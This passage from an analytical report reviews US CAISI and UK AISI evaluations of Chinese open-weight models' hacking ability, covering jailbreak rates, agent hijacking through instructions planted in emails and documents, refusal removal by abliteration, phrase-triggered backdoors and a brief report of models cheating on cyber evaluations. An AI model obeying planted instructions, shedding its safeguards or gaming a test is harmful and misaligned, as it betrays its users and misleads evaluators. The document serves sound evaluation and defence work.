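Two parts of the guidelines could make a release look safer than it is. The first is the role of societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable elsewhere. That is reasonable for a service offered in one country, but people can download weights anywhere, including in countries where companies will make synthetic DNA without checking orders. A cautious developer would have to set its threshold for the least prepared places.

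The guidelines also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open-weight model more capable than those models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light measures. This saves effort on weak models, but the best closed models keep improving, so an open model of fixed ability would need less scrutiny the longer its developer waited to release it, even though it would be just as useful to someone planning an attack. The closed models are also a poor guide to what attackers already have, because their hosts can refuse requests and ban users. Tse and colleagues partly address the shifting baseline by asking developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress has changed the right threshold for release.

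A bad result could stop a release under the guidelines, but they are voluntary and the developer makes the final decision.

Chinese regulators could make such testing compulsory, and they can move quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version of its governance framework. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. A similar standard for open-weight models would have to apply to publishing weights, which the content standard does not cover.

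## CAISI's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

The US government has measured several times how good the leading Chinese models are at hacking, which neither the Chinese filing test nor most of the developers' published results show. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four evaluations of its own, covering six open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It ran the weights on its own servers without the developers' filters, so its results describe the model an attacker would download. They don't show what an attacker could turn that model into by retraining it.

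### A mandate to study foreign models

CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's plans to make the institute the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study the most advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security vulnerabilities or "malign foreign influence" that come with an adversary's systems.

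This explains why CAISI's first report covered prices, download numbers and propaganda as well as hacking. Much of what CAISI measures would help an American company decide whether to build on a Chinese model. That is a different question from how much the model would help someone attack a third party, since a model could suit the company and still be useful to an attacker.

CAISI published all four evaluations under its old name. It became CAISSI after Trump told federal agencies in autumn 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It still evaluates adversaries' systems, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and its work now explicitly includes backdoors, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation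 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The administration also planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information.

### How CAISI runs a model

CAISI downloads a model's weights from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls instead of using the developer's API. It warns that tests through an API could give different results, especially for safeguards. DeepSeek found a large difference of this kind when it tested R1 with and without its filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI also ran the weights itself for its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek.

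CAISI uses the settings the developer recommends, including the system prompt and the maximum amount of reasoning. It ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format that stores the weights less precisely, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. To check for mistakes in its set-up, CAISI repeats a test for which the developer has published a score. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it did the same and added a mathematics contest. A matching score is good evidence that the model is running properly, but weaker evidence for long tasks that require tools.

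For those longer tasks, CAISI gives every model the same simple agent, a program that lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. It also sets a fixed budget in weighted tokens, where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token of new input as 0.23, and each token of total input, including text the model rereads, as 0.02.

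Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 500,000 tokens of new material, and rereads its earlier work so often that its total input reaches 20 million. It has used

200,000 + (0.23 × 500,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 715,000 weighted tokens.

That is within CAISI's limit of one million for hacking puzzles but over its limit of 500,000 for a standard set of software repairs.

Equal budgets make comparisons between models fairer, but they don't represent an attacker who can keep paying for more attempts. Using the same basic agent for every model has a similar drawback. CAISI says its scores on the software repairs tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, tools and budgets. In mathematics, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short prompt from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers, and scores fell by 5–10% without it. If formatting instructions can matter that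 much, an attacker who spends weeks building tools around a model could probably get noticeably more out of it than CAISI did.

CAISI uses both public and private benchmarks. A public benchmark's answers may be in a model's training data, or the model may find them online during the test. CAISI examined records of its own tests on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Private benchmarks largely avoid this problem, but they make CAISI's results harder for others to check.

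### How CAISI turns scores into a single number

CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To estimate this gap, it first combined each model's results into one measure of ability using item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. IRT jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This lets CAISI compare models that have not all taken the same tests. For the V4 evaluation, CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

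CAISI chose the simplest version, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises towards 100% as ability increases relative to difficulty.

The odds of success are the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. Under this formula, they equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten.

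GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460. The ratio of their odds is therefore

10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

Take a task that V4 solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, and GPT-5.5 should solve the task about 93% of the time. The same gap looks different on harder and easier tasks:

| If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task | GPT-5.5 should solve it |
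|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 61% of the time |
| 50% of the time | 93% of the time |
| 90% of the time | 99% of the time |

CAISI expressed the gap in months by comparing each model's ability with that of earlier models and noting when those were released. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had placed V4 closer to the frontier in its own report.

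The method assumes one number can describe a model's ability at everything, which isn't quite true. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking puzzles and V4 an estimated 32%, but on the software repairs GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 74%. The gap varies partly because each benchmark has a different mix of tasks, and both models solve the easiest ones while neither solves the hardest. Even so, V4 seems much closer to GPT-5.5 in some kinds of work than in others.

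V4's overall score is a problem for judging misuse because CAISI gave hacking a fifth of the weight. The rest went to software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's hacking score is also less certain than the others, because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles.

CAISI fitted a separate scale for hacking when it evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Overall, the model performed like GPT-5.2, which was six months old, but at hacking it performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The overall figure therefore overstates how far behind GLM-5.2 was at hacking.

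### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

CAISI's first evaluation, which NIST published on 30 September 2025, compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. In December, CAISI added Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released five weeks earlier. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on two hacking benchmarks and in software repair.

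| Model | CVE-Bench (hacking) | Cybench (hacking) | SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 | 63.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 25.4 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That fits their equal scores on Cybench, but Kimi was 14 points ahead on CVE-Bench. The table also helps readers judge marginal risk, because it includes gpt-oss, which people could already download. Neither Chinese developer's model beat gpt-oss on Cybench, but Kimi K2 Thinking did on CVE-Bench, so it may have given attackers something new.

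In CAISI's most widely quoted result, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI considered R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model.

This large gap shows how easily an unskilled person could get harmful answers from R1-0528. It is much less relevant to skilled attackers, who could remove the refusals from any open-weight model, including gpt-oss.

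CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads to make the agent act against its user. In earlier work, CAISI had used AgentDojo, a public test that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. Because these attacks harm the agent's user, the result is a good reason to be careful about giving DeepSeek's models access to company email, but it doesn't measure how much the models could help a hacker.

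The censorship tests also concern users. In September, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December, it used a larger set of questions to measure how many of the party's talking points each model agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% when asked in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of this behaviour. CAISI ran the weights itself, so a filter on a company's server could not have caused it.

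*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a later study for the evaluation company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages and contexts. Some Chinese models criticised their government freely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the evidence as extensive. The study's measure is broader than CAISI's, since it also counts favourable descriptions of the government and general support for state authority. Its results differ from CAISI's but are compatible with them, because Ozerov tested newer models and a developer can change a model's political answers between versions.

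Neither of CAISI's own 2026 reports includes a censorship test. The V4 evaluation covers only capability and cost. The assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards was fuller, and the results were more favourable than DeepSeek's had been.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

NIST (2026) published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, both overall and in hacking. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it reached 21.4% of the possible milestones. GPT-5.5 reached 40.7% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.2%.

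To interpret these results, you need to know which safeguards were running. CAISI used different arrangements for different tests.

| | American closed models | GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Trained refusals on, system-level safeguards off | Trained refusals on, no filters added |
| Hijacking and safeguard tests | Trained refusals on, system-level safeguards on | Trained refusals on, no filters added |
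| Copies without trained refusals | Not tested | Not tested |

In the capability tests, CAISI wanted to find out how much each model could do, so it switched off the American developers' filters to reduce refusals. In the safeguard tests, it wanted to compare what people would encounter. The public gets GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters, while someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home gets only its trained refusals. This design is sensible, but because GPT-5.5 had filters and GLM-5.2 didn't, the safeguard results don't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less well than OpenAI did.

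GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Answers to jailbroken requests often contained less useful detail than answers to plain ones, so getting past the refusals didn't necessarily help the attacker.

But when CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to develop software exploits without saying why, the model kept working and never declined to use its tools. Ten tasks is a small sample, though if the model refused a quarter of such tasks, the chance of seeing no refusals in ten would be only about 6%. Security professionals develop exploits for legitimate reasons, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. But an attacker can get the same help by leaving out the malicious purpose.

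GLM-5.2's hijacking results were also better than DeepSeek's. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and chose the most effective one for each situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

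A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so the automated test is probably the better guide. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were also likely to work on the weaker ones. An attacker can practise on a private copy of an open-weight model for as long as they like before trying the attack on anyone's agent.

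### What the biology test measures

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI says this benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". CAISI measured detail by counting how many relevant keywords from a marking scheme appeared in each answer.

A marking scheme that counts keywords can score a useless answer above a correct one. If the scheme has ten keywords, an answer that contains eight of them but puts the steps in an order that would never work scores 80% for detail, while a correct answer that contains only four scores 40%.

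A high score therefore shows that a model will discuss dangerous biology at length, not that what it says is accurate. CAISI's capability tests don't measure that accuracy either. Two of them include biology questions alongside physics and chemistry, but the questions test general scientific reasoning. The report includes nothing like Meta's bottleneck tasks or the questions on which OpenAI compared gpt-oss with human experts.

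Readers can't tell from the published results whether even the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai released could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI may have good reasons not to publish a detailed test of biological weapons knowledge, and the benchmark is private.

### Why the misuse results are a lower bound

CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 whose refusals had been removed, though its report mentions abliteration, which means editing a model's weights to suppress its tendency to refuse. CAISI calls its safeguard results a "lower bound" because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. An attacker can get at least as much help as these tests found, and perhaps much more.

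How much modifying a model would raise its scores probably depends on the field. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse to develop exploits, so removing its refusals would add little there. Its ExploitBench score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a copy without refusals could do with the same tools and budget. Further training on hacking could raise the score, though such training did little for gpt-oss.

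The missing test matters much more in biology, where fine-tuning changed gpt-oss most. GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions, and a modified copy might answer all of them. CAISI had the weights on its own servers, so it could have made such a copy. Abliterating GLM-5.2 would have taken far fewer resources than repeating OpenAI's full experiment and would have shown how much of the result depended on refusals.

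CAISI also sets no threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release, and it doesn't rate GLM-5.2's risk. A rating could have helped American hospitals, software companies and other potential targets decide how urgently to prepare, even though an American agency can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed in July. In mid-November, NIST's AI news list included no later evaluation of a Chinese model, but the list was incomplete and omitted the GLM-5.2 assessment.

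### Disputes over CAISI's methods and motives

The government presented the first DeepSeek report as a victory for American AI. Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) emphasized the word "adversary". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

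Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, argues that CAISI found no evidence of malicious behaviour, such as models stealing data. He attributes the jailbreaking results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, and objects that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He is right that being easy to jailbreak isn't evidence of bad intent. Including those models would also have shown how much of the gap was specific to DeepSeek.

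But CAISI did include one other open model, gpt-oss. NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American reference models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss alone compared with DeepSeek. Hartford himself calls gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak. If he is right, the clearest contrast in the 2025 report is at least as much between open-weight models and closed services as between China and the United States.

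CAISI's choice of which American model to use in its price comparison also affected its conclusions. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Someone deciding between DeepSeek and the full GPT-5 would need a different comparison.

CAISI explained in the V4 report that it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini for comparison. On CAISI's ability scale, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 and V4 scored 800, a difference small enough to be measurement error. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

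The rule is reasonable for a customer looking for the cheapest model of a given quality. It is less relevant to misuse, because CAISI used the developers' API prices, while someone running V4 on their own computers pays for hardware and electricity. Those costs determine how many times they can afford to try an attack.

V4 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's five science and mathematics benchmarks, all of them public. It did much worse on the two non-public benchmarks, which test abstract reasoning and rewriting software in another programming language. Outsiders can't run those two tests, so they have to trust CAISI's scores for part of the evidence that V4 is behind.

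In response to the charge that it picked whichever tests made V4 look bad, CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also used the same agent and weighted token budgets for every model. This is a good answer to that charge, but it doesn't settle whether the benchmarks and the equal weighting of the five fields were the right choices, since another evaluator could commit in advance to a different set. CAISI could make its results easier to trust by letting an independent group run the private tests under confidentiality.

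The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and contrasts its picture of a widening gap between American and Chinese models with figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent company, that show a fairly steady gap. CAISI's next report gives some support to the steadier picture. V4 was eight months behind in April, and GLM-5.2 was about six months behind when it came out in June, though two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

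CAISI's later findings are also hard to explain as propaganda. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. Political pressure may have influenced which countries' models CAISI studied and how officials described the results, without necessarily changing the scores.

Some members of Congress worry instead that such tests could miss something. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". For example, a model with a backdoor could behave normally in thousands of tests and change only when it encounters a particular phrase. Looking for backdoors is now part of CAISI's job, but neither the V4 nor the GLM-5.2 report describes a search for one.

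## UK AISI's cyber tests and the joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK's AISI made its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, putting the gap at four to seven months. Later that month AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and in one attempt it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network. Neither publication reports a test of a modified copy of a model.

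### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

AISI based its estimate on 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges. Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical job and little knowledge of security. Another 25 require one to three years' experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

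AISI gives detailed results for one range, "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to pass 32 checkpoints, mostly in order. According to the technology news site TechInformed, these begin with scanning the network and exploiting a website. The model then steals login details, moves between machines, takes over an attacker's control server, tampers with the system that builds the company's software, and copies out data. The later checkpoints take longer and require more specialised knowledge.

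AISI ran each model ten times on this range, with a budget of 100 million tokens per run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from AISI, explains that such budgets count everything a model reads, writes and reasons through. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work before each action would use up the budget in about 1,000 actions.

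The range is also easier than a well-run company network because it has no defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders for this reason. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

### How AISI reads off a lag in months

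Like CAISI, AISI measures an open model's lag by matching it to an earlier closed model of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag was about four months. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

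| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Match on the 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag | About 4 months | About 5 months |
| Match on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

The last entry shows that AISI's headline lag of four to seven months fits DeepSeek V4 Pro less well than the other model. V4 Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when new. V4 Pro must therefore trail the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks, but AISI doesn't say how much more.

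Matching an open model to a closed one also takes some judgement, because closed models are released months apart and an open model can fall between two of them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads AISI's short-task results as placing V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Matching it to GPT-5 rather than Opus 4.5 would lengthen the lag from five months to eight, the same lag CAISI gave V4 Pro on its overall scale.

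The result for GLM-5.2 on the short tasks is more robust. It held at all four levels of difficulty, though the top level has only eight tasks. AISI also repeated the comparison with its full suite of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, and the matches did not change. CAISI used different tests and also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6.

### Why the long attack gives a longer lag

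A model can be good at each step of an attack and still often fail to complete the whole thing. If an attack has 32 consecutive steps, a model that gets each one right 98% of the time will finish about 52% of its attempts, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish only 19%. A test of single steps would show little difference between these models, even though the first completes more than twice as many attacks. Real agents can retry failed steps, which reduces the effect, but small differences in reliability still add up over a long task.

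GLM-5.2's runs fit this explanation reasonably well. It reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cautions that it can't tell from such results whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. An attacker could fairly easily get around the second problem by having a person or another program keep track of the plan, but a missing skill would be harder to supply.

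AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, although it found broadly similar results on the other ranges. I think a defender needs both lags, the shorter to estimate how soon a skilled hacker could use an open model for help with parts of an attack, and the longer to estimate how soon an open model could run the attack by itself.

AISI measures the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities in a model without safeguards. But even when the lag is short, an open model can still be much less capable than the best closed one. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models from just before those jumps.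 AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

The claim that the gap has narrowed is harder to check. AISI compares its new figure with a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, but it hasn't published the internal measurements behind that earlier gap. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gave a public estimate of 4 to 8 months, which is hardly different from the new estimate for cyber. However, that estimate relied on other organisations' data and covered the general gap between open and closed models, not hacking specifically.

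### Costs, refusals and elicitation

Open models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if some get past the point where the model usually stalls, and V4 Pro usually stalled early. The saving is more useful on tasks the model can already do. On short tasks that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

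V4 Pro sometimes refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Removing the refusals would probably have changed the results little, as with CAISI's exploit tests of GLM-5.2.

The results are less informative about an attacker who puts in more work. AISI did no special elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly and overstated their lag. For example, if better tools had let GLM-5.2 get as far as Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, its lag on the range would have fallen from nearly seven months to about four.

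Closed models might also have done better with more effort, in which case some of the error would cancel out when the models are compared, but all of it would remain in an estimate of how dangerous the open model is in absolute terms. AISI doesn't report an experiment to support the word "slightly". *ExploitBench*, a benchmark by Lee and Brumley (2026), shows how unpredictable the effect of extra effort can be. When they added simple reminders during the test, such as telling the model to submit its work or keep going, GPT-5.5 reached an advanced stage of an attack on 22 software flaws instead of 13. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rose from 0 to 3, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

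A larger token budget would probably raise scores too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its ranges rose by a roughly steady amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five closed models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. They tested no open-weight models, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 or V4 Pro would have gained as much.

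Cheating could push the scores in the other direction. AISI announced on 21 July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Neither the open-weight study nor the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reports a cheating rate for the open models.

### What the joint assessment of Kimi K3 measured

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. They ran only some of their cyber tests, citing the way K3 was hosted, and did not explain further. CAISI's combined score for K3 therefore uses only one benchmark, ExploitBench, and is less certain than its scores for other models.

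ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Lee and Brumley give the model a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark measures whether a model can attack people who haven't updated their browser. It doesn't measure whether the model can discover new flaws. There are 16 milestones, in five groups:

- running the faulty code
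- triggering the flaw, for example by making the program crash
- reading or changing memory inside V8's protected area
- reading or changing memory outside that area
- taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code.

For most of the later milestones, the grading software hides a random value in memory and tests whether the model's attack can retrieve it. A model can't pass these milestones just by claiming success, as it might if another AI model graded its answers.

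The table gives the joint results. Its ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives more exact figures.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

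If every milestone counts equally, K3 reached about five of the 16 on a typical flaw, while the American models reached about 12. K3 never reached the last and most serious milestone, running its own code. A half-finished exploit might still help a skilled attacker, but an unskilled one would not have a working exploit.

K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on this benchmark is less certain than it looks. Six days before the joint assessment, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, three points lower than the joint assessment did. The agencies don't explain the change, which is more than a third of the gap between the two models. Results on The Last Ones independently support ranking K3 ahead.

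*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) led with the comparison with American models, which the agencies didn't name. As in CAISI's earlier capability tests, those models ran without their system-level safeguards, so an ordinary attacker would get less from them than the scores suggest. GLM-5.2 is the better baseline for K3's marginal risk, because attackers could already download it. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the attack once.

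The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. An attacker wouldn't have needed to remove its refusals to get this kind of help.

### One completed attack in ten

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, vulnerable and poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and it had access to the network. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts.

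K3 averaged 17 steps, but its runs were uneven. One of the ten attempts succeeded, and the other nine reached about step 15 on average. This was less than half of the work because the later steps are harder.

Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes 22 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. That would be a serious threat to a company that never notices the failed attempts, but a company that notices the first one could block the attacker's way in. The cyber range has no defenders, so the test can't show which case is more realistic.

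The agencies did not say how many months K3 lags behind closed models. The Decoder wrote that the results fitted AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months, but the assessment doesn't identify an older closed model that performed similarly. The lag would seem shorter if measured by when models first completed one of AISI's ranges, which closed models did in spring 2026 and K3 did in July. It would be longer if measured by reliability, because K3 succeeded much less often than the best closed models.

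### What testing before the release could change

The assessment came out four days before anyone could download K3, early enough to warn defenders. Moonshot could have used the results to delay the release or train the model to refuse more requests, though four days was very little time to retrain and retest a model of this size. Like CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, the assessment set no threshold for release and made no recommendation.

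Moonshot released the weights as promised, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The asterisk refers to the licence, which TechInformed says lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Its restrictions apply to companies that sell access to K3 or have products above a certain size, but not to people who run K3 privately.

Testing before release also made it harder to assess modified variants. The weights weren't public, so unless Moonshot supplied them, the agencies could not have fine-tuned K3 or edited out its refusals. A developer could solve this by giving testers the weights early or fine-tuning the model for them. Otherwise, testers have to wait until the weights are released to test what an attacker could make, which is too late to affect the release.

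After the release they no longer had to choose, but neither agency appears to have published such a test. AISI said in its July study that it would run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were available, but its blog listed no results by 25 November. The agencies updated their joint assessment on 12 August without saying what they had changed, and it still contains only the two tests.

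The security firm Irregular published results from a copy of K3 running on servers it chose. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in the firm's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. K3 solved nothing in a harder set that asks models to find flaws in real software. Irregular doesn't give the number of scenarios K3 completed, so the result doesn't show how reliably K3 can complete them. Closed models first completed a scenario in the multi-stage set in early 2026, which suggests that open-weight models lag by roughly half a year or less.

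Irregular doesn't report fine-tuning K3 either. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss suggests that extra training in hacking might add little, but K3 could be different. The Decoder speculates that Moonshot trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught K3 a lot about programming and little about attacks. The agencies did not test this theory, but if it is right, K3 may be weak at hacking mainly because it has seen few examples, and an attacker who supplied them could improve it more than OpenAI improved gpt-oss.

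AISI has also studied the effects of fine-tuning on specialised biology models. In October 2026 it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but AISI found that fine-tuning could undo its effect.

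## Outside researchers' tests, including modified variants

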